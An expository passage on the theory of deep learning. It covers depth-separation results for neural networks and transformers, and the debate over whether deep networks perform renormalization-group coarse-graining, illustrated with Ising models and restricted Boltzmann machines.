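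However, the conjecture is false for two hidden layers. *Constant-Depth Arithmetic Circuits for Linear Algebra Problems* (2024) describes a folklore result that implies small circuits of constant depth for products, and the same idea works for neural networks. It starts from the identity

(1 + tx₁)(1 + tx₂)…(1 + tx_n) = exp[ln(1 + tx₁) + … + ln(1 + tx_n)].

The product x₁x₂…x_n is the coefficient of t^n on the left. Up to degree n, each logarithm is a polynomial in one variable, and Rolnick and Tegmark proved that n + 1 neurons can represent any such polynomial. The first hidden layer therefore needs n + 1 neurons for each input, and the same neurons work for every value of t. The second hidden layer computes the exponential for n + 1 different values of t, using n + 1 neurons for each. The output layer combines the results so that only the coefficient of t^n remains, and scaling the inputs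 down makes the errors from higher-degree terms negligible.

The total is (n + 1)(2n + 1) neurons, which grows only as the square of n. For 16 inputs that is 561, more than grouping needs. For 400 inputs it is 321,201, compared with about 22 million for two layers with groups of 20. This construction also requires enormous weights and precision, so it may be a poor guide to what training finds. The proven exponential gap for smooth activation functions applies only to the step from one hidden layer to two, not to every added layer.

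### Other activation functions and inputs

The number 2^n depends on the theorem's assumptions. An even activation function, for which σ(-z) = σ(z), has no odd Taylor coefficients. Two neurons, rather than four, can then multiply two numbers, because [σ(u+v) - σ(u-v)]/(2σ₂) is approximately uv. Rolnick and Tegmark give a weaker bound that covers this case and still requires about 600 million neurons for 32 inputs.

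The theorem does not apply to the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a very common activation function that returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. A ReLU network computes a function made of flat pieces, so it needs more pieces to approximate a curved function more closely. No ReLU network of fixed size can multiply even two numbers to arbitrary accuracy.

How much depth helps a ReLU network multiply its inputs depends on the range of those inputs. Blanchard and Bennouna (2020), in *The Representation Power of Neural Networks*, showed that two hidden layers with on the order of d^(3/2) ε^(-1/2) ln(1/ε) neurons can multiply d inputs between 0 and 1 to within an error of ε. If the inputs can exceed 1 in size, the product can grow exponentially with d. Gonon, Graeber and Jentzen (2023), in *The necessity of depth for artificial neural networks*, proved that any fixed number of hidden layers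 then requires exponentially many parameters, while a polynomial number is enough if the depth can grow with d.

Gonon and colleagues also constructed smooth functions of d inputs that stay between -1 and 1 and need at least 2^(d/L) parameters in a network with L layers of weights. With 100 inputs, the minimum is about 10^15 parameters for L = 2 and about a million for L = 5.

Such results are much harder to prove for functions that are quick to compute and do not change too steeply. *Size and Depth Separation in Approximating Benign Functions with Neural Networks* (2021) shows that finding such a function that no ReLU network of depth 4 and polynomial size can approximate would settle long-open problems in computational complexity.

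Discrete inputs can remove the difficulty. If every input is +1 or -1, the product depends only on whether the number of -1s is even or odd, and one hidden layer of n threshold units is enough to compute it. The first unit outputs 1 when at least one input is -1, the second when at least two are, and so on. The product is then 1 minus twice the first output, plus twice the second, minus twice the third, and so on. Steep sigmoids can serve as the threshold units.

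### Learning a hierarchy from examples

Theorems about network size don't establish whether training can discover a hierarchy. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, studied this with artificial data from the Random Hierarchy Model. Each class label can produce any of m equivalent groups of high-level features. Each of these features can produce any of m equivalent groups of lower-level features, and so on for L levels. Different features never produce the same group, so a small lookup table is enough to get from a group back to the feature that produced it. Each inverse step therefore takes little computation, which the sufficient-statistics theorem does not guarantee.

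Deep convolutional networks needed about n_c m^L training examples, where n_c is the number of classes. For three levels and groups of two, with eight classes, eight features at each level and eight equivalent groups for each feature, this is 8 × 8^3 = 4,096 examples out of 16.8 million possible inputs. Networks with one hidden layer, which Cagnetta and colleagues tested on two-level hierarchies, needed a number proportional to the number of possible inputs, which grows exponentially with input length.

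The formula reflects how many examples it takes to recognise equivalent groups by their correlation with the label. If there are v possible features at each level, this correlation has a relative size of about (m^L/mv)^(-1/2). Among P examples, a given group appears with a given label about P/(n_c mv) times, so the random fluctuations have a relative size of about (P/n_c mv)^(-1/2). The correlation and the fluctuations are the same size when P = n_c m^L.

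When Cagnetta and colleagues removed these correlations but kept the hierarchy, deep networks failed too. Their error stayed close to that of random guessing even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs, especially when there were many features. Parity is the simplest case of this modified task. A hierarchy therefore helps training only if low-level features already give some indication of the answer. For CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, they guessed three levels and 5 to 15 equivalent groups. These guesses predict that training needs roughly 1,000 to 30,000 examples, which is comparable to what modern networks need, but they are loose enough to make agreement easy.

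### Composition in transformers

Depth also matters for transformers, the networks behind large language models. In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) studied the usual kind of language model, in which each position in the text can draw only on earlier positions. In their task, the prompt contains L lookup tables, and the result from each table determines where to look in the next. A model with L + 1 layers can do this with a number of parameters that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the prompt's length n, while a model with L layers needs a number that grows as a power of n.

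The proof requires no unproven assumptions, but the bound is weak at realistic sizes. For a prompt of n tokens (words or pieces of words), it excludes an L-layer transformer only if the product of the number of attention heads, the dimension of each head and the bits of precision is at most n^(2^(-4L)). For a million tokens, this threshold is about 2.4 with one layer and 1.06 with two, far below the product for any practical model.

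A model can also replace depth by writing down intermediate results. Chen and colleagues show that a single layer, again with few parameters, is enough for the same task if the model writes out the result of each lookup before starting the next.

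## Is deep learning a form of renormalization?

The renormalization group (RG) is a method from physics for finding how a system behaves at large scales. Physicists average away the finest detail, work out how this changes the parameters of the Hamiltonian, and repeat the process on the coarser system. Deep networks also turn detailed inputs into coarser summaries, layer by layer. In 2014 the physicists Pankaj Mehta and David Schwab published what they called an exact mapping between the two. Lin and Tegmark disputed it in the first version of their paper, and the argument changed in later versions.

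### How renormalization works

Lin and colleagues define RG by a set of random variables x, a coarse-graining map R, and the requirement that the Hamiltonian keep its form. If a Hamiltonian H_y with parameters y describes x, then the same formula with new parameters r(y) must describe the coarser variables R(x). Coarse-graining again gives r(r(y)), and so on. Physicists call this path through parameter space the RG flow. Parameters that grow along it are called relevant, those that shrink are irrelevant, and those that stay the same are marginal.

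A chain of magnetic spins shows the whole procedure. In the Ising model, a standard simplified model of a magnet, each spin is +1 or -1, and the Hamiltonian is -J times the sum of the products of neighbouring spins. A positive J makes neighbours tend to align. To coarse-grain the chain, we remove every second spin by summing over its two possible values. A removed spin s between neighbours a and b contributes

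e^(J(a+b)) + e^(-J(a+b))

which is 2 cosh(2J) if a and b are equal and 2 if they differ. A direct coupling J' between a and b has the same effect if e^(2J') = cosh(2J). The new chain is therefore another Ising chain, with half as many spins and the coupling

J' = ½ ln cosh(2J).

Starting from J = 1, successive steps give 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 and 0.01. From far enough away, the spins look independent.

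This method is exact because each removed spin has only two neighbours. On a square grid each spin has four, and summing over it creates an interaction among all four, much as summing over the unrecorded spin did in the earlier example where low order was lost. The next step creates more terms. Physicists therefore need approximations for most systems, and Mehta and Schwab's mapping concerns one of these approximations.

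### A toy model of images

Lin and colleagues illustrate the link with machine learning by treating an image as a brightness φ that varies over a plane. Its Hamiltonian is

H_y(φ) = ∫ [y₀φ² + y₁(∇φ)² + y₂(∇²φ)² + …] d²r

where ∇ stands for a spatial derivative. The coarse-graining map replaces each block of b by b pixels with its average. Distances measured in the new, larger pixels are b times smaller, so the area element contributes a factor of b² and each derivative a factor of 1/b. Term i contains i derivatives and is squared, which gives

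y_i' = b^(2-2i) y_i.

For blocks of 8 by 8 pixels:

| Parameter | What it multiplies | Change at b = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| y₀ | Squared brightness | Grows 64-fold |
| y₁ | Squared first derivative | Unchanged |
| y₂ | Squared second derivative | Shrinks 64-fold |
| y₃ | Squared third derivative | Shrinks 4,096-fold |

The formula has infinitely many parameters, but after a little coarse-graining only the first two, y₀ and y₁, matter. Lin and colleagues call both relevant, although y₁ is, strictly speaking, marginal. The two parameters together set the distance over which brightness stays correlated, √(y₁/y₀). A distance of 80 pixels before coarse-graining becomes 10 of the larger pixels afterwards, which is the same distance in the scene.

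Suppose a classifier has to tell apart two kinds of image that differ in y₀. It can use the coarse image, which has 64 times fewer pixels, and a small network is enough. If the two kinds differ only in y₃, coarse-graining almost erases the difference. Whether the fine detail is noise therefore depends on what the classifier has to distinguish.

### Mehta and Schwab's mapping

Mehta and Schwab (2014), in *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*, start from an approximation method devised by the physicist Leo Kadanoff. Let v be the original spins, with Hamiltonian H(v), and let h be a smaller set of new spins that will form the coarse description. Kadanoff's method couples the two through a function T(v,h) with adjustable parameters, then sums over the original spins:

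e^(-H'(h)) = Σ_v e^(T(v,h) - H(v)).

This defines the coarse Hamiltonian H'. To choose the parameters of T, one compares partition functions. The partition function Z of a system is the sum of e^(-H) over all its states, and -ln Z is its free energy. (Here H may differ from the surprisal by a constant, so Z need not equal 1.) Kadanoff's method makes the free energies of the original and coarse systems as close as possible. They match exactly if T satisfies the trace condition

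Σ_h e^(T(v,h)) = 1 for every v.

In that case e^T is simply the probability of the coarse spins h given the original spins v.

The other half of the mapping is the restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM), a network of visible and hidden binary units with links only between the two groups. It assigns each joint state of the visible units v and hidden units h a probability proportional to e^(-E(v,h)), where the energy E contains a weight for each link and a bias for each unit. Training is unsupervised (the data carry no labels) and adjusts the weights and biases so that the visible units follow the probability distribution of the data as closely as possible. Several RBMs can form a deep network, with the hidden units of one supplying the data for the next.

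Mehta and Schwab connect the two with the equation

T(v,h) = -E(v,h) + H(v)

where H is the Hamiltonian of the data. Substituting this into Kadanoff's formula cancels H and leaves Σ_v e^(-E(v,h)), which is also what determines the probabilities of the RBM's hidden units. The coarse spins and the hidden units therefore have the same Hamiltonian.

If we sum e^T over h instead, we get e^(H(v) - H_RBM(v)), where H_RBM is the Hamiltonian that the RBM assigns to its visible units. This equals 1 for every v only when the RBM reproduces the data's distribution perfectly, so an "exact" RG transformation in Mehta and Schwab's sense corresponds to a perfectly trained RBM. They acknowledge that when the match is imperfect, the two methods differ. Kadanoff's method reduces the gap between two free energies, whereas RBM training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability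 distribution is from another.

The weak point is that the equation connecting renormalization to deep learning is a definition. For any data and energy function E, we can subtract one from the other and call the result T. Mehta and Schwab themselves note that the correspondence does not depend on the form of E. The algebra does not require the hidden units to describe large scales.

### The counterexample and the reply

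Lin and Tegmark first objected to a different claim, Mehta and Schwab's statement that the free energies match "if and only if" the trace condition holds. Since the trace condition guarantees that the RBM reproduces the data, this seemed to imply that matching one number, the free energy, was enough to match a whole distribution. In an appendix to their 2016 paper, Lin and Tegmark constructed a family of counterexamples.

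A single bit x is enough to show how it works. Let H(x) = 0 for both values, so that Z = 2 and each value has probability ½. Now add a hidden bit x' and the joint Hamiltonian

H(x,x') = H(x) + H(x') + K(x) + ln Z̃

where K(0) = 0, K(1) = ln 3 and Z̃ = Σ e^(-H(x)-K(x)) = 4/3.

| | x = 0 | x = 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight, e^(-H) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Original probability | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
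| New weight, summed over the hidden bit | 3/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| New probability | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1 |

Both partition functions equal 2, but the distribution of x has changed.

Schwab and Mehta (2016) replied in September with *Comment on "Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?"*. They agreed that matching free energies is not enough and said they had never claimed otherwise. Kadanoff and his collaborators had warned in the 1970s that a good free energy does not guarantee good values for its derivatives, which are what physicists usually measure. Schwab and Mehta explained that the "if and only if" was a typo. The trace condition implies equal free energies, but the converse is false, and the counterexample violates the trace condition.

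The one-bit case confirms this. Because H(x) is zero, the new weights in the table are also the sums of e^T over the hidden bit. These sums are 3/2 and 1/2, but the trace condition requires both to be 1. The partition functions are still equal, because that requires only that the sums average to 1 under the original probabilities.

Schwab and Mehta are right that the counterexample refutes a sentence in their paper but not the mapping. The mistake was slightly more than typographical, though, because the next sentence in the 2014 paper infers from the faulty equivalence that every exact RG transformation satisfies the trace condition. The argument still holds if "exact" is defined as satisfying the trace condition, which is how Mehta and Schwab use the word later in the paper.

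### Who chooses the features?

Lin and Tegmark kept the counterexample in a revised version dated 29 September 2016, but added two objections that do not depend on it. The first is that the trace condition is too easy to satisfy. If the hidden units are independent of the visible ones, T can depend on h alone, and the condition holds as long as the probabilities of h add up to 1. They wrote that, by this standard, a cat in a thermal bath would count as a renormalized dog if the two animals did not interact.

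de Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and Cheng (2020), in *Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?*, reached the same conclusion independently of the cat. They multiplied a distribution for the visible units by an unrelated distribution for the hidden units and showed that the product satisfies the equations of the mapping. The hidden units then carry no information about the data, so this is neither coarse-graining nor useful learning. The equations are compatible with RG but do not establish it.

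Kadanoff's method has the same gap, since it also allows a useless T. Physicists fill the gap by choosing the form of T with large scales in mind, often by trial and error. The second objection is that RBM training has no corresponding step. To use RG, one must first decide which features matter. In physics these are usually macroscopic quantities such as magnetization, which can be calculated by differentiating the free energy with respect to a chosen parameter, such as an external magnetic field. Raw data come with no such parameter. Lin and Tegmark concluded that renormalization is a special case of supervised learning, not of unsupervised learning.

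The version published in 2017, with Rolnick as a third author, drops the appendix but keeps this second objection. Its example is a liquid that someone is about to touch. The liquid's temperature is nearly enough to predict whether it will burn a finger. The positions of its some 10^23 particles are superfluous, but only because the question is about burns. The conclusion is also softer. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick write that whether to call a procedure renormalization is a matter of semantics, and that it remains to be seen whether ideas such as fixed points give concrete insight into learning algorithms.

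The objection establishes that something has to determine what counts as relevant. But "supervised" is a stretch, because a physicist who averages blocks of spins does not label any examples. The choice of what is relevant is built into the map R. The published paper mentions an exception, the multi-scale entanglement renormalization ansatz (MERA), a method for approximating quantum states. Fitting a MERA to a state resembles unsupervised learning, yet the result can be read as an RG flow because the network's fixed structure already arranges the variables by scale. So an architecture can determine what is relevant without labels. An ordinary RBM, with links from every visible unit to every hidden one, has no such structure, and whether it finds large-scale features has to be tested by experiment.

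### Tests on simulated magnets

The two-dimensional Ising model is a convenient test because physicists know exactly how it behaves. Above a critical temperature of about 2.27, in the usual units, the spins are disordered at large scales, and below it most of them align. At the critical temperature, the spins form clusters of every size, and the system looks statistically the same after coarse-graining. At any other temperature, each RG step makes the magnet look further from critical, hotter if it started above the critical temperature and colder if it started below.

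Mehta and Schwab trained a stack of RBMs, with layers of 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units, on 40-by-40 grids of spins just above the critical temperature. Each hidden unit came to depend on a compact block of spins, and the blocks grew from layer to layer, as in Kadanoff's picture. The training gave the network no information about which spins were neighbours. It included a penalty that pushed weights towards zero, which favours hidden units with few connections but does not favour nearby spins over distant ones, so the locality must have come from the data. Mehta and Schwab judged the resemblance to RG from pictures of the weights and did not check whether the coarse spins had the statistics that RG predicts.

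Iso, Shiba and Yokoo (2018), in *Scale-invariant Feature Extraction of Neural Network and Renormalization Group Flow*, compared RBMs with RG numerically. They trained the RBMs on 10-by-10 grids at 25 temperatures from 0 to 6, with 1,000 examples at each temperature. They then passed a grid to the hidden units and back to the visible ones repeatedly, and used a second network to estimate the temperature of the results. With 100 or fewer hidden units, grids that started at temperature 0 or 6 moved towards the critical temperature and stayed there, whereas RG moves away from it. With 225 or 400 hidden units, the grids reached the critical temperature and then continued to higher temperatures.

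These results are weaker evidence about the mapping than they may seem. The grid keeps all 100 spins throughout, so the procedure does not coarse-grain anything. Passing patterns back and forth is also a standard way to draw samples from an RBM, and in the long run the samples follow whatever distribution the RBM has learned. So an RBM trained only on hot grids made every grid hotter, and one trained only at temperature 0 made every grid colder. This does not explain why an RBM trained on all 25 temperatures settles near the critical one instead of producing a mixture. Iso and colleagues conjecture that critical grids, which have clusters of every size, combine the features of all the others. The RBM still settled near the critical temperature when they left the temperatures closest to it out of the training data.

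De Mello Koch and colleagues repeated this experiment and measured how correlations in the resulting grids fall with distance. At the critical temperature, the correlation between two spins should fall as the distance to the power -1/4, so doubling the distance reduces it by only 16%. The RBM's grids agreed well with this. The correlation of a second quantity, built from products of neighbouring spins, should fall as the inverse square of distance, or by 75% with each doubling. The RBM's grids did not reproduce this, so they matched the expected large-scale structure but not the small-scale structure.

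The same researchers also tested the original proposal, that each layer performs one RG step. They trained two stacked RBMs on 30,000 grids of 32 by 32 spins, reducing 1,024 units to 256 and then 64. For comparison, they averaged the same grids in blocks of 2 by 2. In both cases, each coarse unit correlated mainly with a local patch of the original spins, and the correlations within patches fell off with distance at a similar rate. But a single RBM that went straight from 1,024 units to 64 produced similar patches, so such patches are not evidence of step-by-step renormalization. On larger grids, some hidden units also responded to several separate patches.

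The temperature test was clearer evidence against the proposal. Repeated block averaging gave grids with estimated temperatures of about 2.3, 4.8 and 11, roughly doubling at each step. In a stack of three RBMs, the temperature jumped in the early layers and then stopped rising. It jumped even for grids that started at temperature 2, which RG should make colder, and for grids at the critical temperature, which RG should not change. When the input was at 2.7, the third layer was cooler than the second. So although trained RBMs do coarse-grain these magnets, their layers do not follow the RG flow.

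### Relevance without labels

A different training goal might bring networks closer to RG. Maciej Koch-Janusz and Zohar Ringel, in *Mutual information, neural networks and the renormalization group* (2018), proposed one that needs no labels. They take a block of spins, ignore a buffer zone around it, and call everything beyond the buffer the environment. They define the best coarse variable for the block as the one with the most mutual information with the environment, meaning that it reveals the most about distant spins.

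For example, suppose a block consists of two random bits. The first agrees with a distant bit 90% of the time, and the second is independent of everything outside the block. If we can keep only one bit, either is equally good for reconstructing the block. But the first carries 0.53 bits of information about the environment and the second carries none, so by Koch-Janusz and Ringel's criterion we should keep the first. An RBM has to model both, because both are part of the data.

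This answers Lin and Tegmark's claim that one cannot tell from raw data which features are relevant. The distant part of the system replaces the label y, and the coarse variable approximates a sufficient statistic for that part. But the criterion still depends on choosing to define relevant as informative about things far away. It also needs a notion of distance, which pixels and spins have but the columns of a medical database may not. De Mello Koch and colleagues raise the same difficulty for recognising RG in general data. Even in photographs, the shape of a cat's pupil may determine the classification while providing little information about the rest of the picture.

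De Mello Koch and colleagues suggest, as future work, one way the RG might inform learning algorithms. If one could tell from simple statistics of the training data which of a network's weights are irrelevant in the RG sense, one could set those weights to zero and train only the rest. The toy image model shows why this might work, since its scaling formula identifies the negligible parameters before any training. But the formula requires a known Hamiltonian, and for most data finding the Hamiltonian is the hard part.
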